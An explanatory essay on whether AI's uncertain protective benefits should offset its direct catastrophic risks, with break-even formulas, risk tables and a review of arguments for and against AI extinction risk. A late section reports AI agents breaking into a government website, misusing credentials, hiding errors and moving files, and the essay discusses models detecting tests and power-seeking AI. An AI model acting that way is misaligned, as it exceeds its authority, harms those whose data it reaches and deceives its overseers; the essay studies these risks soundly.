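# Should AI's Uncertain Protective Benefits Count Equally Against Its Direct Risks?

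## How AI's risks and protective benefits are set against each other

Advanced AI may increase the risk of catastrophe, because people could use it to make weapons or could lose control of it. It may also reduce the risk of other catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine design. Judging whether a particular AI system makes the world safer requires weighing these effects against each other, and the evidence for them is rarely of equal quality. Researchers and developers disagree about how much a poorly supported benefit should count.

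Suppose a company wants to build a powerful new AI system. Its managers concede a 4% chance that the system will cause a catastrophe, say the deaths of a billion people, in the next fifty years. They point out that the world already faces a 10% chance of a catastrophe on that scale over the same period, from causes such as pandemics and nuclear war. They expect the system to cut that 10% to 5% by helping to detect new diseases and design drugs against them. Adding the system's own 4% gives a total of 9%, which is less than the current 10%, so by their account the system makes everyone safer. If a critic objects that no AI has ever stopped a pandemic, the managers can answer that an AI killing a billion people is also unprecedented.

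The 4% in this made-up case is the *added risk*, the probability of catastrophe that developing or deploying the AI introduces. The 10% is the *background risk*, the probability of catastrophe over the same period if nobody builds the AI. The expected drop from 10% to 5% is the *protective benefit*, a reduction in background risk attributed to the AI. The *baseline* is the course of events without the AI, against which the managers measure any change. The *net change in risk* is the total probability of catastrophe with the AI minus the total without it, here about minus one percentage point. This figure is approximate because adding 4% and 5% counts twice the cases in which both an AI disaster and some other disaster would have struck. The critic is complaining about an *evidential asymmetry*, a difference in how well supported the claims on the two sides are, which is separate from how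 large the effects would be.

### Two tests

A regulator could judge the company's plan on added risk alone, setting a ceiling of perhaps 1% and refusing any system above it. The plan adds 4%, so it would fail whatever its effect on pandemic risk. A regulator could instead apply a net-change test, which compares total risk with and without the system and approves the plan if the system lowers it.

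The net-change test requires a figure for the benefit. If a regulator leaves that figure blank because the pandemic evidence is too thin to use, the benefit in effect counts as zero, and the plan shows a rise of four points. Under an added-risk test, by contrast, the regulator can stay agnostic about protective benefits.

People use both tests, sometimes in the same speech. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). But he said the world should not accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). So he lets benefits offset scams but seems to apply an added-risk test to catastrophes. Taken literally, that test would stop any system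 with a nonzero chance of catastrophe, so Altman presumably has some threshold in mind.

The main objection to considering only the risk an AI adds is that refusing the AI also carries risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that humanity has no risk-free baseline and must choose between "different risky trajectories". Without superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds), people still face some existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss), and Bostrom expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive.

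The danger an AI can add also depends on how dangerous the world already is. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives an extreme example. It imagines a world in which 3,000 molecular biologists could each end civilisation, and treats a superintelligence as number 3,001. Its arrival shortens civilisation's median remaining lifespan by 28 days. If lifespan is inversely proportional to the number of such people, as the paper's formula implies, that world had only about 230 years left before the superintelligence arrived. With ten such people instead of 3,000, the same formula gives a loss of roughly 6,000 years. The 28-day figure depends on counting a superintelligence as one more biologist, which anyone worried about AI would dispute. But even if the AI were far more dangerous than a biologist, the harm it could add would still depend on the baseline, because civilisation might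 be destroyed by someone else first.

### State risk and transition risk

Added risk and background risk often differ in timing. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction largely to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. A *transition risk*, or step risk, arises once, during a change. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence.

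If the annual probability of catastrophe is a constant δ, the probability of at least one catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − (1 − δ)^*t*. A state risk of 0.1% a year therefore comes to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. Suppose a transition carries a one-time risk of 5% but, if it succeeds, permanently removes the state risk. Over ten years, the transition looks five times as dangerous as remaining in the current state, but it looks safer over any period longer than about 51 years. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the transition raises or lowers total risk, because they have chosen different periods.

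Bostrom's analogy for this is heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease runs a small risk of dying each day, and it mounts up. The operation packs a much larger risk into one afternoon but may cure the condition. (Bostrom goes on to model the life expectancy of people now alive, which is a different quantity from the probability of catastrophe.)

The analogy assumes that a successful operation cures the disease, but much of the argument over AI is about whether a successfully built system would remove the other dangers. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, assumes that total risk stops rising once there is an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended. McAleese reasons that such a system would by definition be powerful enough to eliminate the remaining dangers. This may be a reasonable simplification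 for a model, but defining the system this way gives no evidence that a real one would eliminate those dangers.

McAleese shows how the two kinds of risk trade off when deciding whether to delay superintelligence. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that by about one percentage point. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. If those were the only other dangers, a year's delay would cut AI risk by ten thousand times as much as it added in natural risk. Hurrying would reduce total risk only if background risk were accumulating faster than about 1% a year. McAleese calls both AI figures very uncertain, but the gap is so large that they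 could be far off without changing the comparison with natural risk. The protective case for building superintelligence soon therefore has to rest on human-made dangers like engineered pathogens.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a broader case against halting technological progress. They let the annual risk of catastrophe, δ, vary with the level of technology. The probability of surviving to time *t* is exp(−∫₀ᵗ δₛ ds), so humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the area under the risk curve is finite, which requires δ to fall towards zero. A civilisation that freezes its technology at a level where δ is above zero is therefore certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. As an example, they imagine sending the world back to 1924. The annual risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear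 standoffs again, and enough repetitions would end in catastrophe. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, and conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

That conclusion helps an AI developer less than it might seem to. In the simplest model, it holds only if technology is on course to become safer, and the philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert this without much defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond with a second model in which richer societies choose to buy more safety. Their basic result also concerns speeding up all technologies together, so it does not cover speeding up AI alone. The argument is weaker still for transition risk. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, running it sooner does not change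 the odds of disaster, while never running it avoids the risk.

The risk from AI may not be confined to the transition either. Bostrom mentions a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI carries a constant annual chance of extinction for as long as people run it. In that model, the added risk accumulates as the background risk does, and no safe period follows the transition.

### Who claims protective benefits

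Bostrom claims that aligned superintelligence could help states avoid war, counter new bioweapons and advise on the likely consequences of large decisions. These benefits require alignment, so they arrive only if the added risk from AI has not already come true.

Reducing the risk of war would lower existential risk partly through indirect effects. In a 2020 interview, Ord told Andy Fitch that ruling out war between great powers might remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century, since such rivalry drove the development of the atomic bomb and the nuclear escalation that followed. Ord's total includes the risk from AI, so some of that tenth may be part of AI's direct risk rather than a separate risk that AI could reduce.

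Leaders of AI companies make similar claims more loosely. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he would be "very worried about society today" without the prospect of transformative AI, which he said would help with climate and disease. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has argued for AI's benefits in long essays. People inside these companies also state the added risk. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

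Some statements that sound like claims about AI's protective benefits are mainly about other benefits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, says that the benefits of artificial general intelligence "outweigh these risks, provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken". The benefits it lists are mainly higher living standards, faster science and lower barriers to innovation, with examples from schooling and drug discovery. All of these could happen even if the total probability of catastrophe went up. The paper also proposes using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which does reduce catastrophic risk, but as a defence against attackers who have AI themselves. In the terms used here, that mostly lowers the added risk and leaves the background risk about the same.

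### How the argument runs in public

The protective claim is a minority view even among optimists, at least on one well-known podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed the Lex Fridman podcast, which runs interviews of two to three hours with guests who include many AI researchers and executives. The study covered episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that the researchers could not obtain. Language models summarised each guest's statements about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and the chains of premises behind them, including unspoken premises. Two models did this independently, and a third compared their output and made the final decisions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains. Both accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found anything made up.

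Of the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. When Koçak and colleagues grouped them by mechanism, the argument that superintelligent AI would solve other existential threats appeared in six chains, from five speakers. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Optimists on this podcast more often denied that AI adds risk than argued that its benefits would offset that risk. Among the pessimists, twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity.

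The premises of the protective argument, as catalogued, are that humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and that advanced AI can neutralise them and help people with problems beyond their present abilities. The conclusion is that AI is more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it. That conclusion depends on the net change in risk, but the premises cover only how AI could reduce background risk. Without a premise about how much risk AI adds, the comparison is unsupported.

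Koçak and colleagues also paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions. They traced these contradictions to the premises where the disagreement starts. Causal claims made up 40% of these starting points but only 29% of all premises, and forecasts made up 26% but only 11% of all premises. Claims about present facts were underrepresented (19% of starting points against 39% of premises), as were claims about values (11% against 17%). The speakers were podcast guests, not a representative sample of experts, and the speakers in most pairs never debated each other. Still, the pattern fits the company and its critic, who both think a billion deaths would be terrible but disagree about what the system would cause.

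### Three treatments of a weakly supported benefit

Suppose the critic is right that the managers' five points of protection have much less evidence behind them than the four points of added risk. A regulator using the net-change test could still count the benefit in full, reasoning that five points is the best estimate anyone has. The regulator could instead apply an *evidential discount*, which gives an estimated effect less weight because its evidence is weak, and count only half the benefit, for example. Or the regulator could exclude the benefit until someone produces better evidence.

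| Treatment | Benefit counted | Total risk with the AI | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full | 5 points | 9% | −1 point |
| Discount by half | 2.5 points | 11.5% | +1.5 points |
| Exclude | 0 points | 14% | +4 points |

Whether the same system looks protective or dangerous depends on how the regulator handles the evidence. But the table doesn't discount the 4% added risk, and the critic may be wrong about which side has better support. Shah and colleagues concede that precautions against severe harm from AI rest on relatively limited evidence, because waiting for conclusive evidence would take too long. If the regulator also halved the added risk for the same reason, the total would be 9.5%, and the system would look slightly protective again.

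## What makes a claim about risk speculative or concrete

Halving one side's estimate but not the other's is fair only if the halved side has weaker support. People who think a side has weaker support usually call it speculative. A *speculative claim* rests mainly on untested steps, with little observation of the effect or its parts. A *concrete claim* is one whose causal steps people have largely observed, measured or tested. Most claims about AI and catastrophe fall between the two, and a claim can be well supported in one respect and poorly in another.

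### Five features to check

The protection the managers promise depends partly on stopping pandemics. For that to happen, the system must spot a new disease early and design a drug that works in people. Factories must make the drug in bulk, governments must distribute it, and people must take it.

How speculative a claim about risk is depends partly on how many of its steps are untested. Consider the claim that an AI-designed drug could stop a fast-spreading new virus. Factories make drugs in bulk every day, so that step adds little doubt, but no AI-designed drug has yet stopped such a virus. It also matters whether the whole effect has happened before. Large asteroids have hit the Earth, so that danger is beyond dispute even though strikes are rare.

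A test can support a claim only if some result would count against it. If the managers promise a working drug within sixty days of receiving a virus's genome, a test can show that they broke the promise, but almost any course of events is compatible with a promise that AI will make humanity safer in the long run. The long-run benefit is also hard to measure. Even if the system lowered the risk, twenty years without a pandemic would hardly show it, because most such periods pass without a catastrophe anyway.

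The last feature is whether the claim depends on other people's cooperation. Laboratory tests of the system cannot show whether governments would share the drug or patients would trust it.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose each of the five steps has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the managers get their five-point reduction only when every step succeeds, the expected reduction is less than one point.

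Untested steps also make the answer less certain. If the managers know only that each step's chance is between 50% and 90%, the product could be anything from 3% to 59%.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusts this way of reasoning and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of winning it. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

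Yudkowsky describes several errors. People forget that success at one stage is evidence about the next. If the first of the managers' steps has a 70% chance of success, but succeeding would raise the chance of each later step to 90%, the chance that all of them succeed is 46%. People also overlook alternative routes. If there are two independent ways to stop a pandemic, each with a 17% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 31%. And because people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, a motivated sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages, since ten steps at 70% each give an overall chance of 3%.

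The objection works better as a list of mistakes to check for than as a general rule. Trump's nomination doesn't by itself discredit the method, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route seemed far more likely than the rest. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10% gets a 65% chance of disaster.

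Arguments for AI catastrophe are also chains of claims. The best-known is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

| Carlsmith's claim about the period to 2070 | Probability |
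|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
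| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six claims gives about 5%. Using low and high figures instead gives results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, about a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith was aware of the problems Yudkowsky describes, and noted that catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the breakdown pushes estimates down because it treats safety as what happens unless several things go wrong. The reviewer would rather ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which might also take many steps.

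Counting steps therefore doesn't show that AI's protective benefits are more speculative than its direct risks. Koçak and colleagues studied arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. They suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. Such counts are also easy to distort, since speakers left about a third of their causal premises unspoken. For example, "AI will cure diseases and make us safer" sounds like a short argument because most of its steps are unstated.

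### Differences that are not about evidence

People have other reasons for treating AI's risks and benefits differently, and they can easily mistake these for a difference in evidence.

The moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it is separate from the strength of the evidence. Suppose a vaccine kills one recipient in a million and saves one in ten thousand, and large trials support both figures. The evidence is equally good on both sides, but a doctor who gives the vaccine will cause the rare deaths. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and better data on the benefit would not change their minds.

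Whether a harm is reversible is also separate from how well supported the prediction of it is. We can predict equally well that a library will lose a manuscript permanently if it burns its only copy, and temporarily if it lends that copy out for a week.

The size of an effect doesn't determine how well supported a claim about it is, so a claim about a huge effect can be more concrete than a claim about a small one. Physicists can be confident that a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth would do enormous damage, while nobody may know whether a new herbal tea shortens colds by an hour.

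In the company's case, the disaster the AI system might cause and the disasters it might prevent would each kill about a billion people, and the deaths would be equally irreversible. Size and reversibility therefore give no reason to weigh the two sides differently, but the difference between causing deaths and failing to prevent them might. A critic who would still refuse the system after seeing excellent evidence that it stops pandemics has a moral objection, and obscures it by calling the benefit speculative.

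### The argument that extinction is the speculative side

Many people turn the critic's complaint around. In their view, AI's benefits are the concrete side and AI-caused extinction is the speculation. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative", in an interview that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Investors and academics have defended versions of this view, which can be put together as follows:

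1. Intelligence has a long record of improving life, and AI provides more of it.
2. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and no test could refute the prediction that it will.
3. The misbehaviour of current systems does not support that prediction.
4. If the danger became real, people would see it coming and have time to act.

In a 2023 essay for the venture capital firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that intelligence has a good record. He cites research in which smarter people do better at work, in health and in much else, and credits human intelligence with a roughly 10,000-fold rise in living standards over 4,000 years. But the research compares people with one another, and the history concerns human minds. The essay doesn't measure AI's effect on individual outcomes or living standards, so applying this record to AI is an untested step. Intelligence has also created some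 of the background risk that AI is now supposed to reduce. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points out that quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and materials science but also helped produce nuclear weapons.

A claim about risk may be speculative because no result could refute it. Andreessen asks what would falsify the claim that AI will kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the fullest recent version of this complaint, in response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they want the theory to make predictions about existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour in today's chatbots is weak evidence, because companies trained them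 to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office.

If hostile behaviour by an AI would raise someone's estimate of the danger, its absence must lower that estimate at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the drop is small, since both a safe system and a dangerous one would probably seem friendly for now. But years of friendly behaviour must still lower the estimate somewhat, and they ought to say by how much.

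The complaint is weaker against extinction risk in general. Evidence could show that several of Carlsmith's premises are false, for instance if systems that plan ahead proved to be of little use. The lack of any past case is also not decisive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. This was harder to say in 1945, when, as Nielsen recalls, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But physicists had already tested much of the theory behind the bomb, whereas nobody has a comparably tested theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

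The same standard would also rule out much of the case for AI's protective benefits. People who claim that AI will greatly reduce the risk of pandemics could maintain that claim even after a bad pandemic by saying that the next one would have been worse.

**Current misbehaviour is too mild to support the argument for catastrophe.** Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that AI systems pick up unintended goals. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But the argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. An agent could want power without going that far, just as a person can want money without being willing to rob a bank. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to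 imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do. Bommasani and colleagues cite findings that models can often detect when someone is testing them, and a model can describe good behaviour without reliably behaving that way. Thorstad's main point holds despite this, because there is still a gap between collecting keys and disempowering humanity. But a gap in an argument does not make its conclusion false, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish it. Catastrophe could also happen without an AI that seeks power, and Nielsen worries more about people using AI to discover cheap and destructive technologies.

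Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on humans for its chips, electricity and raw materials, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. They add that this would change only if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, and that each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. Barnett and colleagues likewise expect AI to pass through a long middle stage. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world.

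Carlsmith also expects warnings and thinks people may well respond to them in time. But capabilities could grow too fast, cautious developers could lose out to competitors, and a dangerous system might behave well until it no longer had to. The prediction that people would intervene also depends on cooperation between governments and rival companies, which is one of the features that make a claim speculative. Richards and colleagues are sceptical only about extinction by a rogue superintelligence. They accept that flawed or misused AI could kill millions of people, giving autonomous nuclear weapons as an example.

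Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine one version, that such talk increases investment in AI, and find no evidence that it does. Even if the complaint were right, it would affect how much attention extinction deserves but not how likely extinction is.

Extinction risk remains speculative after these replies. But that weakens the "very unlikely" part of Mitchell's description. If the evidence is too thin to support a high probability, it is probably too thin to support a confidently low one.

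### What people have observed so far

Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific report, wrote that by mid-2025 there was clear evidence that AI had contributed to scams, sexual images made without consent, biased decisions and breaches of privacy. They described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but still unclear.

Some of that category has since become more concrete. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines during a test run broke into an Australian government website holding Medicare statistics. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Sean Mitchell, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, with no sign that it had seen patients' personal details. The Australian government has since planned a dedicated AI regulator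 and "significant penalties", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

In September, OpenAI disclosed six other cases, in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online, among other things (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, a delay that matters for anyone counting on early warnings.

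These incidents are good evidence that capable agents sometimes exceed their authority, and they counter the objection that examples of unintended behaviour come only from simple game-playing programs. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because outsiders see only the cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. None came close to a catastrophe. The fourth step of Carlsmith's chain requires more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith stresses that even this is far from humanity losing control.

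AI's benefits include real scientific achievements. Nielsen notes that AlphaFold and similar systems overtook the best human scientists on protein problems after training on public data, and that DeepMind's AlphaChip has helped design several generations of Google's chips. Evidence of direct effects on people's health is harder to find, though Koçak and colleagues mention measured reductions in loneliness among users of AI companions.

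None of this yet reduces catastrophic risk. A protein model that helps chemists find a drug has improved one step, but the drug still has to work, reach people in time and save more lives than existing methods would have. A new capability can also be used to cause harm. Swoboda and colleagues describe an AI system built to design medicines, which researchers showed could easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. The same capability could therefore increase added risk while reducing background risk, and we can't tell from its existence alone which effect would be larger.

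At the scale of a billion deaths, both of the company's figures are extrapolations. The 4% of added risk is extrapolated from small cases of AI escaping its limits, in which agents broke into a website and misused credentials. The five points of protection are extrapolated from models that have solved scientific problems and might help prevent a catastrophe. It is hard to say whether the first kind of evidence is closer to causing a catastrophe than the second is to preventing one, and neither gives much reason to prefer 4% to 1% or 10%.

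The evidence can change quickly. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months between their draft and their final report. About a year later, an agent had broken into a government website. If widely used agents stopped exceeding their authority for several years, that would be evidence against the risk of losing control. The protective claim would be stronger if an AI-designed drug measurably cut deaths in an ordinary outbreak. The managers could then call the drug-design step concrete, but they would still have to show that the drug could be made and distributed fast enough in a pandemic.

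## How large a protective benefit would have to be

The company can only guess at the added risk and the protective benefit, but its managers can still work out how much protection would offset a given added risk. Some plans fail at this stage, before anyone has to judge the evidence for the benefit.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the added risk and *b* the background risk. Let *r* be the share of the background risk that the AI removes if it causes no catastrophe itself. The AI causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *a*, people face whatever background risk is left, which is *b*(1 − *r*). The total risk with the AI is therefore:

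*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b* × (1 − *r*)

Without the AI, the total is *b*. The AI breaks even when the two totals are equal, and solving for *r* gives:

*r* = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

The expressions in brackets are odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of one to nine. To break even, the AI must remove a share of the background risk equal to the odds of an AI catastrophe divided by the odds of a background one. When both probabilities are small, that share is roughly *a* divided by *b*.

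The company's plan adds a 4% risk, so it must remove 37.5% of the 10% background risk to break even. The managers expect it to remove 50%, which by their figures would lower the total risk to 8.8% (simple addition gives 9%).

| Added risk | Share of a 10% background risk that the AI must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 4% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 100% |
| Above 10% | No share is enough |

The last row holds because an AI can't remove more than all of the background risk, so its protective benefits can't justify adding more risk than that. Someone who thinks the world faces only a 1% chance of catastrophe without AI must reject a system that adds 2%, however good it is at medical research.

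The formula treats both kinds of catastrophe as equally bad. That fits the company's case, where either would kill a billion people, but many people fear an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. If both are equally severe, an AI that halves a 10% background risk could add a direct risk of up to 5.3% without raising the overall risk. If an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people and a background one a billion, the same AI could add only about 0.6% before expected deaths rose.

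The formula also assumes that the AI either fails at the start or begins protecting people immediately. If the AI took the first ten of the fifty years to become useful, and the background risk were the same every year, even a perfect defence would remove only about 80% of *b*. Finally, the formula covers one fixed period, and a longer period would make an AI with a one-time risk look better.

### A benefit that may not arrive

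Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI cuts background risk by 90%, and a 70% chance that it doesn't cut it. Total risk falls in proportion to *r*, so we can set *r* to the expected reduction, 27%. The highest tolerable added risk is then about 2.9%, compared with 9.1% if the 90% cut were certain.

The managers' own benefit depended on five steps that had about a 17% chance of all succeeding. An AI with a 17% chance of halving the background risk could add only about 0.9% in direct risk, less than a quarter of what the managers concede.

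These figures already allow for the chance that the benefit never arrives. Whether weak evidence justifies a further discount is a separate question.

A larger benefit may also come with a larger added risk. An AI that could cut the risk of pandemics and war by 90% would have to be very capable, and it would probably be harder to control than one that could cut it by 10%. Managers who raise their estimate of the benefit because the system is more powerful than they expected should usually raise *a* too.

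### Safer tools and waiting

The comparison so far has been between the AI and a world that does nothing else about pandemics or war. *Separability* is whether people could get the same benefit from safer technology, without the AI that adds the risk.

Suppose again that an AI would halve a 10% background risk, but that better disease monitoring and a drug-design program unable to act on its own could together remove 30% of that risk without it. The alternative to the AI is then a 7% risk. If the AI would still bring the background risk down to 5%, its advantage is only two percentage points, and the highest tolerable added risk falls from 5.3% to about 2.1%. The company's 4%, which was tolerable in the original comparison, would now be too high.

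This example assumes that the AI mostly repeats what the safer tools would do. If the AI could instead halve the remaining 7% risk, it could add up to about 3.6% risk of its own without raising the total. If safer tools alone could bring the risk down to 5% and the AI could do no better, no added risk would be worth taking.

A government deciding whether to permit the AI should compare it with the best alternative the government could realistically carry out. Otherwise, its own neglect of public health becomes an argument for accepting a dangerous system. The managers might object that nobody is going to pay for the monitoring. If so, a forecaster should leave the monitoring out of the baseline, but the government should include it because it can decide to fund it.

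The policy version of this point is *differential technological development*, which McAleese takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it, especially those that protect against risks from nature or other technologies. In the formula, faster work on vaccines lowers *b* directly, and slower work on advanced AI gives researchers time to lower *a*. Slowing dangerous biotechnology also stops *b* from rising during that delay.

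The rival strategy is to build superintelligence before engineered pathogens and other dangerous technologies arrive. People would then face only the transition to AI on their own, because an aligned superintelligence could help with the later dangers. If superintelligence came last, they would face all the other dangers without its help and then AI as well. McAleese objects that hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe, which could cancel out the gain. Differential development avoids this problem, but it requires countries and companies to cooperate on what to slow down, and McAleese notes that war or severe climate change would make cooperation harder.

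Even without safer tools, an AI that passes the break-even test can be a bad choice today if the same AI could be built more safely later. In the earlier example, a one-time risk of 5% was worth taking over a century because it removed a background risk of 0.1% a year. But suppose each year of safety research cuts the remaining one-time risk by a tenth. Waiting the first year would then reduce that risk by half a percentage point and add only a tenth of a point in background risk. Waiting would remain worthwhile until the one-time risk fell to about 1%, which would take roughly fifteen years. The total risk, including the background risk during the wait, would then be about 2.5%, compared with 5% for building the AI today.

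### Published estimates of the two risks

The best-known figures come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives his personal estimates of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
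| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

In 2022, McAleese combined the risks from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen and other human-made dangers, treating them as independent, and got about 8%. Because this is close to the 10% for AI, McAleese concluded that it was unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would raise or lower total risk. Including the smaller dangers brings the background risk to about 8.7%. AI would then have to remove 116% of the background risk to break even, so even an AI that removed every other danger would leave total risk slightly higher.

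That result is much too precise for the estimates behind it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude". If the estimate for AI risk were 3%, an AI would have to remove about a third of the background risk to offset the risk it adds.

The figures also don't quite measure *a* and *b*. Ord estimated risks in the world as he expected it to develop, which may include advanced AI. If he already expected AI to help prevent some pandemics, the risk without AI would be higher than 1 in 30. The AI figure assumes that people will put serious effort into making AI safe. McAleese thinks the risk would probably be far higher without that effort.

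*Critical review of The Precipice* argues that Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and AI are both too high. Dividing every figure in the table by ten would hardly change the break-even share, which depends mainly on the ratio of the two risks. But if the pandemic figure alone were wrong, and the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the background risk would fall from 8.7% to about 5.7%, and the most risk that AI could justifiably add would fall with it.

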